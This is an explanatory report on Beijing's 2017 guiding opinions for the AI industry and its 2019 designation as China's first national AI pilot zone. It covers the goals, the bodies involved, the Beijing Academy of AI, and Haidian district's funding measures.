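# Beijing's 2017 guiding opinions on the AI industry and its 2019 designation as a national AI pilot zone

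## Why Beijing wrote an AI industry policy in 2017

On 26 December 2017 the city of Beijing published its "Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Technological Innovation to Cultivate the AI Industry" (the guiding opinions), a policy to build up the city's AI research and AI companies by 2020. In February 2019 China's Ministry of Science and Technology (the Ministry) approved Beijing as the country's first national new-generation AI innovation and development pilot zone. A pilot zone is a city or county where officials try out AI applications, policies and social experiments. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission (the Commission), the city government's department for research and innovation policy, worked on both the guiding opinions and the pilot zone.

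The guiding opinions followed a national AI plan released five months earlier. Beijing was also deciding which industries to keep as it moved factories out, and Shanghai and other cities were trying to attract the same AI companies.

### The national plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation AI Development Plan* (the national plan), which set goals for three dates.

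| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some fields |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws and ethical norms for AI; capacity to assess and control its safety |
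| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A fuller system of laws, norms and policies |

In Chinese statistics, the core AI industry means firms whose main products are AI itself. Statisticians count it separately from the wider industries that use AI, whose boundary is much harder to draw. The aim for 2030 was to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center", as translated by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) in *Full Translation*.

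The 2020 target of 150 billion yuan, about $23 billion at the exchange rate of late 2017, meant roughly quadrupling the core industry in three years. The Chinese Institute of Electronics estimated the industry at about $5.6 billion in 2017 and forecast more than $22 billion in 2020, according to the Beijing economy and information technology commission's *Beijing AI Industry White Paper* (2018). The forecast is close to the target, though the forecasters may well have had the target in mind.

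The State Council encouraged local governments to build AI clusters of companies and skilled people based on local strengths, but it set no numerical targets for individual cities. It promised national trials in regions with a good base in AI, where officials could experiment with institutions, regulation and training and pass on what worked. The 2019 pilot zone is a trial of this kind. The State Council also wanted national AI parks inside existing high-tech zones, and cheap workspace for AI startups near universities. Beijing had China's first national high-tech zone, Zhongguancun, and many of the country's best universities.

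The office in charge of the national plan is inside the Ministry. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay from a Washington think tank, counts 15 other agencies taking part in it. According to the essay, the Ministry is small but controls most of the central government's research money, which gave any city with AI ambitions a reason to maintain good relations with it.

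### Guiding opinions and the bodies behind them

Guiding opinions (*zhidao yijian*) are a common form of Chinese government document. The leaders who issue them set a direction and assign tasks to the departments below them. A company that ignores them breaks no law, but it may miss out on subsidies or land because departments draw on the opinions when they write the rules for allocating both.

In December 2018, three Beijing departments, including the Commission, issued the Beijing economy and information technology bureau's *Registration Directory for the Ten High-Precision Industries* (2018) to carry out the policy documents of December 2017. New companies can use the directory when they register, and officials are to treat it as a basis for decisions on tax, finance, staff and land. A joint meeting of thirty offices, including the cultural relics bureau, interprets and revises it. The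 city's education commission cited the same 2017 documents as part of the basis for its *Action Plan for Integrating AI and Education*.

The guiding opinions on AI had senior backing. Beijing's city government issued them jointly with the city's Communist Party committee, which ranks above the government and its departments.

Among those departments, the Commission handles research and innovation, the economy and information technology commission (the economy commission) handles industry, and the administrative committee of Zhongguancun Science Park runs the high-tech zone. The economy commission became a bureau in November 2018, according to the bureau's *Beijing Industry Yearbook 2018* (2018). All three departments answer to the city government, and their work on AI overlaps. In August 2025, for example, the Commission and the Zhongguancun committee were among the issuers of a three-year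 plan for AI in scientific research, as Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) reported.

The Ministry is outside this chain of command. It answers to the State Council, as does the Beijing government, because the city has the same rank as a province. The Ministry can guide the Commission's work, fund projects in Beijing and grant or refuse national titles such as pilot zone, but the Commission takes its orders from the city.

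### What Beijing already had

Xu Qiang, the Commission's director, told a news conference on 26 December 2017 that Beijing was well ahead of the rest of the country in AI. China Daily's *Beijing's AI industry to reach advanced level by 2020* (2017) reported his figures. As of September, the city had nearly 400 AI companies, the most in China. It also had more than half of the country's key AI research institutes and over ten national key laboratories. In the first nine months of the year, 51 AI projects in Beijing drew 10.24 billion yuan ($1.56 billion), more than half of all investment in Chinese AI.

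Counts of Beijing's AI companies vary widely by source. New America cites industry reporting that gave Beijing 160 of the country's 400 AI startups, or 40 percent. The white paper, using investment databases, found 1,070 AI companies in Beijing in May 2018, out of 4,040 nationwide. Growth explains little of the gap between Xu's 400 and this 1,070, because the white paper's chart of founding dates shows that more than 900 of the companies existed before 2017. The white paper counted a broader range of companies. It also gives Beijing a smaller share, with 26 percent of the country's AI companies and 35 percent of those with venture capital. Beijing was strong by every count, but anyone measuring later growth against Xu's 400 needs to know what he included.

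Most of these companies were young. About 57 percent had not raised money beyond an A round, the first major round of funding. Some 61 percent were in Haidian, the district around Zhongguancun. The white paper also described Beijing as far behind the United States in original research and short of senior AI researchers, and raised concerns about its dependence on others for advanced chips and precision sensors.

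### Zhongguancun's plan of autumn 2017

The science park's administrative committee acted before the city did, releasing an action plan for the AI industry, covering 2017 to 2020, at the end of September. It published a policy explaining the plan on 24 November. China Daily's *Zhongguancun determined to develop AI industry* (2017) called it the first regional policy in China to support the AI industry.

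Zhongguancun then had about 250 AI companies with over 7,800 patents, and 42.9 percent of China's AI startups, according to official statistics in China Daily's *Zhongguancun aims to become China's leading AI player* (2017). The committee wanted more than 500 companies by 2020, more than five of them internationally influential, and more than ten open platforms for research and product development. It also wanted AI used on a large scale in more than two specialised fields. Its chosen research areas were chips and sensors, operating systems and basic software, core algorithms, systems integration, and basic theory.

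English-language reports give two figures for the industry's target size, one ten times the other. In October, China Daily's *Zhongguancun* (2017) gave it as over 50 billion yuan ($7.53 billion). A month later, China Daily gave it as over 500 billion yuan ($75.6 billion), and Xinhua's *Zhongguancun releases plan to develop AI industry* (2017) also used the larger figure. The discrepancy is probably a translation error. Chinese counts large sums in *yi* (亿), units of a hundred million, so 50 billion is written as 500亿, which a translator could misread as 500 billion.

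The smaller figure of 50 billion yuan is also more plausible because it is a third of the State Council's 2020 target for China's core AI industry, and the science park had over 40 percent of the country's AI startups. The larger figure of 500 billion yuan is more than three times that target, so it could be right only if the committee was also counting the wider industries that use AI.

### Competition from other cities

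Shanghai issued its own opinions on carrying out the national plan in November 2017, and the Shanghai economy and informatization commission's *14th Five-Year Plan for the AI Industry* (2021) treats them as the start of the city's AI drive. In December 2017 Shanghai announced an agreement with 15 leading AI organisations to form a cluster. According to New America, the authority for Lingang, a development area in Shanghai, signed up organisations including the Beijing chip designer Horizon Robotics and the innovation centre of Baidu, which is also based in Beijing.

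Also in November, Wuhan's Donghu high-tech zone set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year for recruitment and innovation. Tianjin, Beijing's neighbour, drew up a plan for 2018 to 2020. The Tianjin government's *Overall Action Plan for the Intelligent Technology Industry* (2017) includes among its principles the slogan that industry comes first and the entrepreneur is the boss. By February 2018, Guangdong, Jiangsu and at least four other provinces had published some kind of AI policy.

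Beijing had reason to worry about competition from other regions, which the white paper lists among the city's main difficulties, along with the cost of living. AI specialists faced high costs for housing, schooling and obtaining a *hukou*, the household registration that gives a resident full access to local services. But the white paper appeared in June 2018, so it is better evidence of what officials feared afterwards than of why they wrote the guiding opinions. Beijing published ten sets of guiding opinions at once, and they probably took longer to draft than the few weeks between Shanghai's announcement and Beijing's, so rivalry may have sped up the work without prompting it.

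New America's two analysts doubt that any of these policies had achieved much by then. They argue that Chinese governments were benefiting from private development already well under way. Xu's own figures fit that view, since the companies and the investment were in Beijing before the city had an AI policy.

### The ten high-precision industries

Beijing issued the guiding opinions on AI as part of a package of policies, all released the same day, on "high-precision" industries (*gaojingjian*, literally "high, refined, cutting-edge"). The Beijing statistics bureau's *Categories of High-Precision Industrial Activity* (2017) defines these as technology-intensive industries, supported by others that lead in efficiency and returns. The bureau traces the policy to Xi Jinping's visit to Beijing in February 2014. After that visit, the city began moving out what officials call "non-capital functions",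 activities that a national capital does not need.

For the package the city chose ten industries:

- next-generation information technology
- integrated circuits
- medicine and health
- smart equipment
- energy saving and environmental protection
- new-energy and smart vehicles
- new materials
- artificial intelligence
- software and information services
- science and technology services

Zhang Boxu, head of the economy commission, presented the package on 26 December, according to the University of Science and Technology Beijing's *Beijing Announces Guiding Opinions on Ten High-Precision Industries*. The city had looked for industries that had national support and strong prospects, matched its existing advantages, and would not put more strain on its land and resources.

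Beijing promoted ten industries even though its master plan calls for "reduced" development and less industrial land. Zhang said the two goals were part of one policy, because moving old industry out freed the space that new industry needed. He expected manufacturers to vacate about 37 square kilometres by 2020 and high-precision manufacturing to take up about 9, a net cut of 28. Existing businesses could stay unless they were covered by the city's 2017 list of polluting processes and equipment to be phased out. The city also planned for some of the growth to happen in Xiong'an, the new urban area under construction in neighbouring Hebei province, and was steering Zhongguancun's companies and researchers there.

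Beijing still uses the "high-precision industries" label. These industries made up 27.4 percent of the city's economic output in 2020, according to the Beijing municipal government (2021), which by then had broadened the original list of ten industries. Their share was 34.6 percent in 2025, and the city government's *Plan for High-Precision Industries in the 15th Five-Year Period* sets a goal of 40 percent for 2030. Because the definition changed, part of the rise may come from how the industries are counted.

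AI suited the land policy better than most of the ten industries. The 2018 directory divides the ten into 210 lines of business. Smart equipment accounts for 80 of these, nearly all of them manufacturing. AI accounts for six, and five of those are software, services or chip design, which need offices and computers. The sixth is making sensors and other key devices, and the city ruled out any heavily polluting stage of their production.

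## The December 2017 guiding opinions: goals, tasks and the Commission's part

The guiding opinions on AI fill about seven pages in Chinese. Like the other nine documents in the high-precision package, they consist of general principles, goals, tasks and supporting measures. The city released all ten under one cover notice, Jingfa 2017 No. 27. The private Sibaide Industrial Policy Research Institute (斯百德产业政策研究院) (2022) reprinted the full text in a compilation of AI policies from China's pilot zones. The goals in the reprint match those in the economy commission's white paper word for word, a good sign that the reprint is accurate.

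Under the opening principles, companies were to lead on technology, while the government handled policy, planning and the business environment. The city also wanted to take part in global AI research and governance and to encourage open source, the practice of publishing software for others to use and change.

### The goals for 2020

By 2020 the city wanted:

- AI technology and applications at the "world advanced" level overall, and some key technologies at the "world leading" level
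- several landmark results in original theory and frontier technology
- internationally influential AI researchers and teams, and a number of distinctive, innovative companies
- an AI innovation centre with global influence, in its first shape
- much stronger support from AI for the economy and society, with AI as an important new source of growth for the city

"Advanced" (*xianjin*) means roughly level with the best, and "leading" (*lingxian*) means ahead of them. Beijing kept the national plan's date of 2020 for drawing level, but it wanted to lead in some technologies five years ahead of the plan's schedule. This was less bold than it looks, because so much of the country's AI research was already in Beijing that any Chinese technology to lead the world early would probably come from there. The city also never named the "key technologies", so success in one or two narrow fields might be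 enough to meet the goal.

The goal of an innovation centre is more modest in the Chinese text than in China Daily's English report. China Daily reported that Beijing was to become a hub with global influence by 2020, but left out the Chinese word *chubu*, "initially" or "in preliminary form". So a centre that had only begun to take shape would meet the goal.

### Research and industrial clusters

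The first of the four tasks was to build a research system. The city listed eight areas of theory, which also appear in the national plan. Five are closer to application, including swarm intelligence (many agents or people solving a problem together) and systems that combine human and machine judgement. The other three are advanced machine learning, computing modelled on the brain, and quantum computing for AI. The city also wanted researchers to work with neuroscientists and cognitive scientists.

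After theory, the guiding opinions listed core technologies: chips, language and speech processing, software that organises and reasons over knowledge, and autonomous vehicles and machines. To develop them, the city promised to support open-source platforms and "new-type" research institutions, through which well-known scientists, companies or startup teams could pool resources. It invited foreign AI companies to open basic research institutes in Beijing. Industry alliances were to build a shared platform with Tianjin and Hebei.

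The city's second task was industrial clusters. It chose products including operating systems, AI chips, service robots, virtual reality, smart devices and technology for self-driving cars, and it gave five places separate roles.

| Place | Role in the guiding opinions |
|---|---|
| Zhongguancun Science City, in Haidian | Frontier research, major technology projects, international standards and a base for startups |
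| Future Science City, in Changping | Trial applications and demonstration projects, using the research strength of major companies |
| Huairou Science City | Basic theory and research across disciplines |
| Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, in the south-east | Smart manufacturing, robots, logistics and self-driving, in line with the national industrial programme Made in China 2025 |
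| Zhongguancun National Innovation Demonstration Zone, the high-tech zone with parks across the city | AI trials and an AI industrial park |

The first four belong to a wider city scheme, "three cities and one zone". According to the economy commission's yearbook, the science cities produce research and the zone turns it into products. The city mostly fitted AI into this existing division of labour. It specified no projects, dates or floor space for any of the five roles.

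### Applications, the military and infrastructure

The third task was to put AI to use. The city wanted trials in manufacturing, farming, logistics, finance, business services and the home. Its ideas for farming included smart farms, automated indoor growing and a system that uses farm data to guide decisions. In public services, the city chose education, medicine and elderly care. It also wanted AI in traffic management, environmental protection, public security and emergency command, and planned "smart society" demonstration areas as part of governing a very large city.

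The guiding opinions mention military use in three places. One general principle is that technology should move in both directions between civilian and military use, and that the two sides should share research resources. The list of fields for AI trials includes "civil-military integration", the Chinese term for this policy. The most direct passage calls on officials to guide defence research on AI into civilian products and to quickly embed AI technologies of all kinds in defence innovation. The city named no project, military partner or sum of money.

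In September 2017, before the guiding opinions were issued, the Zhongguancun committee, Haidian's government and a centre under the Ministry launched a contest for civil-military technology, according to the economy commission's yearbook. A software company linked to Peking University won second prize in December with a tool that finds flaws in computer code.

The fourth task covered infrastructure: 5G networks, connected sensors, networks for factories and self-driving cars, and an energy network to match supply with demand in real time. The city planned supercomputing and cloud centres as part of its joint development with Tianjin and Hebei. It also wanted information security technology under domestic control. In the same passage, the city briefly promised to strengthen data security and privacy while supplying data for AI research.

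### The five supporting measures

The city promised a coordination group under the vice-mayor in charge. Its members were the Commission, the economy commission, the Zhongguancun committee, the development area's committee and the relevant district governments. The group was to settle major tasks and policies and press departments to carry them out. The city also wanted think tanks to study AI.

**Law and policy.** Officials were to step up research on AI regulation, ethics and social problems, push for a legal and ethical framework, and speed up work on rules for fields where AI was close to use, such as self-driving cars and medical robots. Beijing had companies in both fields. The white paper lists Baidu among those working on self-driving, and Tinavi (天智航) as a developer of medical robots. The city also planned a trial reform to open public data so that residents and companies could find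 commercial uses for it, alongside existing policies on data protection.

The city promised to spend more public money on basic research and to support early-stage work through the Beijing Science and Technology Innovation Fund. It encouraged leading companies and industry alliances to set up their own AI funds, and wanted private investors to join major projects through public-private partnerships.

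Beijing planned to recruit leading AI scientists and their teams and to train more people itself, especially early- and mid-career researchers. It wanted people who understood research, business and a particular industry. Universities were to create AI degrees and expand postgraduate training.

The heading on environment covers technical standards, intellectual property, public education about AI, and work. The city called for faster research on how AI would change employment and what skills new occupations would need. It also promised a system of lifelong learning and job training.

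The passages on law and ethics have no deadline, and the city made no regulator responsible for them. Beijing had moved ahead of the national plan's timetable on technology, but it did not adopt the plan's 2020 date for the first ethical norms and regulations.

Beijing moved faster on self-driving than the wording of the guiding opinions suggests. According to the white paper, the city published two trial documents on testing self-driving cars on public roads in December 2017, the same month as the opinions. The documents covered only testing, and six months later the white paper still treated legislation on self-driving as a long-term matter.

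### A policy without figures

The guiding opinions contain no targets for AI output or the number of companies, and no budget. A likely reason for the missing budget is that the city supported the high-precision industries as a whole. According to the economy commission's yearbook, the city's finance, land and personnel departments issued separate policies for these industries. The city also had a 20 billion yuan fund for them. AI companies could apply for such money, but no share is known to have been set aside for them.

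Unlike the AI opinions, the guiding opinions on integrated circuits in the same package did set a target. The city wanted its main companies to be able to design chips at 7 to 10 nanometres, a measure of how advanced a chip's manufacturing process is. The yearbook also describes a general aim for companies in the ten industries to spend at least 3 percent of their main revenue on research. The AI text does not include this aim, which would be a low bar for most AI startups anyway.

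Shanghai chose the opposite approach in its 2017 policy, which the Sibaide institute also reprints.

| Goal | Beijing | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Technology by 2020 | World advanced overall, world leading in some key technologies | World advanced in some fields |
| Size of the AI industry by 2020 | No figure | Over 100 billion yuan |
| Application scenarios | No figure | About 60 |
| Demonstration projects | No figure | 100 or more |
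| Innovation platforms | No figure | About 10 |
| Industrial clusters | No figure | About 5 |
| Model companies | No figure | About 10 |
| Technology by 2030 | No goal | Among the internationally advanced overall |

An application scenario is a setting where people put AI to real use, such as a port or a hospital. Shanghai also divided its industry target by sector, with 30 billion yuan for self-driving and 20 billion each for robots, smart hardware, software and chips, which adds up to 110 billion.

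Beijing's technology goal was much more ambitious than Shanghai's. Beijing aimed to reach an advanced level overall by 2020, and Shanghai by 2030. But Shanghai also promised to support research on "strong" and "super" AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human intelligence in general, and proposed safety testing and certification for AI in public settings. Beijing's text includes neither. Both cities promised an ethical framework without giving a date.

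Shanghai's figures make failure easier to detect, but they need careful interpretation. Its 100 billion yuan figure would be two-thirds of the national 2020 target for core AI, so the city was almost certainly counting a wider range of companies. Its "smart hardware" includes servers, security cameras and parts for medical equipment, and its self-driving sector includes driverless trains. Officials can also easily inflate the number of application scenarios by splitting one hospital project into several.

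There is a reasonable case for Beijing's approach, because research quality is hard to measure and a target for the number of companies may encourage officials to register weak ones. Zhang Boxu of the economy commission described the ten documents as a road map for industry and a signal light for companies, according to the University of Science and Technology Beijing's account of the launch. Such guidance can work without numerical targets, and the Zhongguancun committee had already set some for its own area that autumn.

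Nobody can judge from the guiding opinions alone whether Beijing met its goals, because the city did not say how it would measure "advanced" or "leading", or who would decide. An assessor can look at research papers, company revenue or AI's share of the city's economy, but has to choose the measure and the pass mark. An official who wanted to declare success in 2020 could do the same. The goal of making AI an important source of growth comes closest to being testable, but the city gave no starting figure or threshold for it.

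### Who wrote the guiding opinions

The economy commission's yearbook states in its review of 2017 that the economy commission and the Commission jointly led the drafting of the ten documents, which then went out in the name of the city's Party committee and government. This is strong evidence for the Commission's role, because the economy commission and its successor produced the yearbook and had little reason to give another department credit it had not earned.

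The yearbook's statement covers the ten documents as a set and does not specify which of the two departments led the drafting of the AI document. Several facts suggest it was the Commission. Its director, Xu Qiang, presented the figures on Beijing's AI industry at the launch, although Zhang was also there. The AI document begins with research, which is the Commission's field, and the Commission comes first in the coordination group's list of departments.

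The yearbook summarises six of the ten documents in detail and leaves out those on AI, new materials, new-energy vehicles, and science and technology services. Science and technology services clearly fall within the Commission's work, so the two departments may have divided the ten documents between them, with the economy commission later describing the ones it knew best. But the yearbook gives no reason for the selection, and the other four may have been left out for lack of space.

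The economy commission also had an interest in AI. The 2018 white paper records that the economy commission guided the paper's writing and the creation of the Beijing Frontier International AI Research Institute. It could well have written the passages on products and industrial clusters. The safest reading is that the Commission jointly led the whole package and was probably the main drafter on AI.

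According to the university's account, the Commission's head said at the launch that Beijing's role as a national centre for science and technology required an industry-led chain of innovation, with the high-precision industries as the key link. On this view, a research department had to work on industrial policy as well as fund laboratories.

The Commission's place in the coordination group suggests it would do much of the daily work, but the vice-mayor was in charge. The city gave the Commission no power over the other members and did not require the group to publish progress reports.

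## The 2019 pilot zone: what was approved and what Beijing did

Beijing's city government applied for the pilot zone in letter Jing Zheng Han [2019] No. 11. The Ministry of Science and Technology (2019) replied on 20 February in letter Guo Ke Han Gui [2019] No. 27, citing the national plan as its basis. The application's number dates it to 2019, so the Ministry answered within about seven weeks.

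The Commission announced the zone the same day, Xinhua reported in *Beijing launches pilot zone for AI development* (2019). The central government posted the letter on its website on 25 February, according to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The Ministry addressed its reply to the city government, not to the Commission. The Commission may well have drafted the application, since it is the Ministry's counterpart in the city and was the first to report the news, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

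### The Ministry's letter

According to an English summary by the legal information service LexisNexis, the Ministry says in the letter that it supports building the zone and that Beijing should use its strengths in people and technology, take a leading role, and reform its institutions to create better conditions for AI innovation.

The Ministry then asks the city to organise more AI research, put more effort into original work and expand trial applications. It hopes for internationally advanced results in theory, technology and applications, and wants Beijing to become a global source of AI innovation. The zone should also support the city's "top-level and cutting-edge industries", almost certainly a translation of *gaojingjian*, the label for the ten industries of 2017.

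LexisNexis's summary includes no figures, deadline or funding. Beijing received a national title and a general direction that was mostly already in the guiding opinions. The Ministry asked for "advanced" results and set no date, which was, if anything, less demanding than Beijing's earlier statement that some of its key technologies would lead the world by 2020.

The Commission's announcement was a little more specific about regulation, saying that the zone would launch platforms for AI applications and that officials would use what they learned there to work out policies and rules. It also mentioned coordinating government, universities and companies, and making Beijing a major producer of AI theories, ideas and talent.

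### The rules that came six months later

The Ministry of Science and Technology first explained in general terms what a pilot zone was in its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone*, issued on 29 August 2019. By then it had already approved Beijing and Shanghai. It planned about 20 zones by 2023, mostly cities, with a few counties.

The guidelines give each zone four tasks:

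- **Applications:** try out AI in fields such as manufacturing, farming, medicine, transport and care for elderly and disabled people.
- **Policy trials:** test new rules on matters such as opening and protecting data, intellectual property, safety management, recruitment, tax and social security.
- **Social experiments:** run long-term studies, across several disciplines, of how AI changes people's and organisations' behaviour, the structure of employment, and incomes.
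- **Infrastructure:** build networks, data centres, computing capacity and open platforms for AI research, and release public data securely.

An applicant city needs a core AI industry of more than 5 billion yuan and related industries of more than 20 billion. It should normally have a national high-tech zone or innovation demonstration zone. It also needs strong AI research, good data and computing facilities, a published AI policy, a special AI fund, and an office or procedure to promote AI.

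The city writes a construction plan, and its provincial government reviews the plan and sends it to the Ministry. Experts, mostly from the two national committees on AI strategy and AI governance, then assess it. If the Ministry approves the plan, the city must submit a report by the end of each December. The Ministry promises to evaluate the zones "in due course" and to recommend successful policies to the rest of the country. It offers support through "policies and resources" without naming a sum, and expects local governments to put in more money.

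Beijing did not have to meet these conditions, because the Ministry had approved it six months earlier, but it would probably have met most of them. The city had about a quarter of the country's AI companies. Based on the Chinese Institute of Electronics' national estimate for 2017, the same share of the core AI industry would be worth about 9 billion yuan, well over the threshold. It is less certain that Beijing would have met the special fund condition, because the city is not known to have had a fund just for AI in February 2019.

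The guidelines gave the Commission a formal role. Each zone's yearly report goes through the science and technology department of its province or province-level city before it reaches the Ministry, and in Beijing that department is the Commission. Because Beijing is both the zone and the province-level government, the Commission checks its own city's report.

The guidelines also put more weight on applications than the Ministry's letter to Beijing, which focused on original research. Their first principle is that applications should drive the zones. CSET lists the strengths the Ministry saw in each of the first 11 zones. Beijing's were its research institutes and experts, while many of the others had data, an industrial base or settings for applying AI.

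In October 2019 Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told a conference in Beijing that the city's zone should base its next steps on applications and healthy development. Li also said the zone had made "positive progress" since its approval, but gave no examples. Huanqiu's *2019 Beijing Zhiyuan Conference Opens* (2019) reported the speech.

### Which body did what

The guiding opinions had put a vice-mayor's coordination group in charge, but the best-known measures came from several bodies. Two of these measures were in place before the Ministry approved the zone.

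| Measure | Date | Lead body | The Commission's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-test rules for self-driving cars | December 2017 | City transport, traffic police and economy departments | None |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | November 2018 | The Commission and Haidian district | Co-founder |
| Fifteen measures for AI | May 2019 | Haidian district | None |
| Beijing AI Principles | May 2019 | The academy's ethics centre | Indirect, as the academy's co-founder |
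| AI and education plan | 2018 or later | City education authorities | None |

### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

On 14 November 2018 Beijing launched the Zhiyuan Action Plan for AI research and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (the academy) to carry it out. The Ministry and the city government guided the plan, according to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018). Xu Qiang, the Commission's director, said the plan was meant to build an open AI platform and joint laboratories, train researchers and bring universities and companies together.

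*AI Politics Is Local* (2020), from DigiChina, a research project on Chinese technology policy, points out that the plan had no specific stated goals and that no major public document accompanied it. DigiChina counts the pilot zone among the projects connected with the plan. In the guiding opinions, the city had promised to support "new-type" research institutions. The order of events suggests that the academy grew out of the guiding opinions and that the city could then cite the academy when it applied for the zone.

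The minister of science and technology, Wang Zhigang, and Beijing's mayor, Chen Jining, attended the founding ceremony, and Xu took part in the unveiling. *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (Deng, 2018) describes the academy as the latest in a series of new institutions, after one for brain research and one for quantum information. Huang came from Peking University, one of the academy's backers. The others included Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi and Megvii, which specialises in image recognition.

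Beijing Daily reports that the Commission and Haidian district launched the academy. *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of researcher Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, says the same and adds that the Ministry supported them. Xu was still involved a year later, when he helped to open the academy's centre for open data.

The academy is not known to have published a total budget, but its largest early programme gives some idea of the scale. In April 2019 it said it would support 100 outstanding AI scientists a year until 2021, giving each more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) a year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). If all 300 had received the money at once, the programme would have cost more than 150 million yuan a year. The scientists could work on anything except topics on a list that the academy kept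 private.

Recruitment was slower than planned. The academy meant to choose 100 scholars in 2019, Huanqiu reported at the programme's launch, but had chosen 69 by the end of October. DigiChina looked at 65 of them and found that only four worked in the private sector. Three years after the academy's founding, Beijing Daily counted 94 part-time scholars, less than a third of the planned 300. That number may leave out people whose funding had ended, but the programme probably still fell well short.

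Ding doubted that the academy added much to technical research. The academy had presented Objects365, a collection of labelled images for training software to recognise objects, as the largest of its kind in the world. Ding noted that the paper introducing it was Megvii's work, and that its acknowledgements listed a national research programme and a Beijing one as well as the academy. He also asked why Megvii and the online retailer JD.com needed the academy for joint laboratories when they could work directly with a university. His "cynical take" was that the academy mostly let officials believe they were doing something exciting in AI, though he made an exception for its work on ethics and safety.

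The academy's later record partly answers Ding's question. According to Beijing Daily, the academy had helped to publish more than 1,470 papers in its first three years and had obtained 44 patents. The papers are weak evidence, because the scholars had jobs elsewhere and might have written many of them anyway. Wudao, a model with more than a trillion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), is better evidence, because the academy developed it as its own project and by then employed more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers.

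The academy also set itself goals with deadlines, which the Zhiyuan plan lacked. It wants to be one of the world's top three AI research institutions within ten years of its founding, and to help make Beijing one of the top three AI cities by 2028.

### The Beijing AI Principles

In May 2019 the academy's Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety, led by Zeng Yi, released the Beijing AI Principles for developing, using and governing AI. DigiChina described them as among the first guidelines from a Chinese government-backed organisation to deal with privacy, freedom and rights in AI. It thought they might shape later regulation, but called them "still vague" and said companies would have to help put them into practice.

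DigiChina and Huanqiu credit the principles to the academy. The Commission had helped found and support the academy but is not known to have written or approved the principles.

The principles were the closest Beijing came in these years to the ethical framework promised in the guiding opinions. They appeared before the end of 2020, the State Council's target date for the first ethical norms. But the research institute that published them had no power to make companies follow them.

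### Haidian's fifteen measures

On 17 May 2019 the Haidian District People's Government issued its *Fifteen Measures for Accelerating the Innovation-driven Development of Artificial Intelligence*, citing support for the national pilot zone as one of its reasons. The measures offered money on a scale that neither the guiding opinions nor the Ministry's letter had mentioned.

| Purpose | Haidian's offer |
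|---|---|
| Institutions and teams that make major breakthroughs | Up to 200 million yuan, decided case by case |
| Core technology, such as chips, algorithms, operating systems and sensors | Up to 10 million yuan per project |
| Open-source and shared AI platforms | Up to 10 million yuan per platform |
| Demonstration projects in transport, medicine, finance and other fields | Up to 10 million yuan per project |
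| Companies' research and testing costs | Up to 30 percent, with a limit of 3 million yuan |
| Setting technical standards | Up to 3 million yuan |
| Industry conferences or competitions | Up to 30 percent of the cost of each, with a limit of 5 million yuan |
| Industry alliances | Up to 1 million yuan |
| Startup fund for AI scientists, with the academy | 2 billion yuan in total |
| AI industry guidance fund | 1 billion yuan |

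The guidance fund was to invest in other funds as well as directly in companies, and to allow early-stage projects more time to produce returns. Haidian also promised AI companies at least a million square metres of space, some of it in converted old buildings. It would treat winners of the Turing Award or the Fields Medal, the top prizes in computing and mathematics, much like breakthrough teams.

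Most of Beijing's AI companies were in Haidian, so a district policy could reach them. The two funds had a planned total of 3 billion yuan, a large sum for one district when the city's fund for all ten high-precision industries was 20 billion. Because the fund sizes were plans and the grant amounts were maximums, they do not show how much Haidian spent. The district gave no total for the grants.

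Applications for research money opened on 28 October 2019, according to *Funding available for AI startups in Beijing* (Xin, 2019). *Innovation crucial for AI firms, say experts* (Xin, 2019) reported that companies and platforms could get up to 30 million yuan ($4.2 million). This is consistent with the May measures, which allowed the district to give especially important projects up to 10 million yuan a year for three consecutive years.

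The management committee of Haidian's science park, which is also the district's science and information technology bureau, interprets the measures. The Commission has no formal role in them. It was linked to the startup fund through the academy, but Haidian controlled the grants.

### Self-driving cars and schools

Beijing's road-test rules for self-driving cars are an early example of the policy trials that the Ministry later asked pilot zones to run. The municipal government had the transport department, the traffic police and the economy commission set up a joint body to run the tests. A committee of experts in fields including cars, computing and law was to assess applications each month.

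A company had to test its car on a closed site first. On public roads, the car needed a test driver with at least three years' driving experience who could take over at any time, and a recorder that kept data from at least 90 seconds before a crash. The company also needed at least 5 million yuan of accident insurance per car. After an accident, it had 24 hours to hand over the driving data. The test driver counted as the legal driver even when the software was in control, so the city could apply existing traffic law without deciding whether a machine can be at fault.

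The rules required companies to report accidents and each time a car left self-driving mode. These reports gave officials evidence for future legislation, and the requirement turned one of the vaguer promises in the guiding opinions into a working procedure. But the city published the rules 14 months before the Ministry approved the zone, so they cannot be a result of the zone.

The city's plan for AI in education has goals for 2020, 2025 and 2035. Beijing wanted a first version of a system for training AI specialists and doing AI research in place by 2020. The plan sets out 15 tasks, from AI lessons and activities for schoolchildren to new university courses that combine AI with subjects such as psychology and law. It also includes research on AI ethics and on how machines behave.

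The education plan has no figures for students, courses or spending, but it requires officials to name who is responsible for each task, draw up yearly plans and monitor progress. That is more than the guiding opinions required of the coordination group. A dedicated leading group was to run the work, and the city's existing groups on education reform and science reform were to help coordinate it.

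### No public plan for the zone

Beijing has no public construction plan for its pilot zone. The Sibaide institute's 2022 compilation, which covers 17 zones, includes plans written specifically for the zones in Tianjin, Hefei, Chengdu, Xi'an, Suzhou and Changsha, but for Beijing it lists only the guiding opinions and Haidian's fifteen measures. Chongqing's city government published its plan in June 2020, five months after the Ministry approved the zone there.

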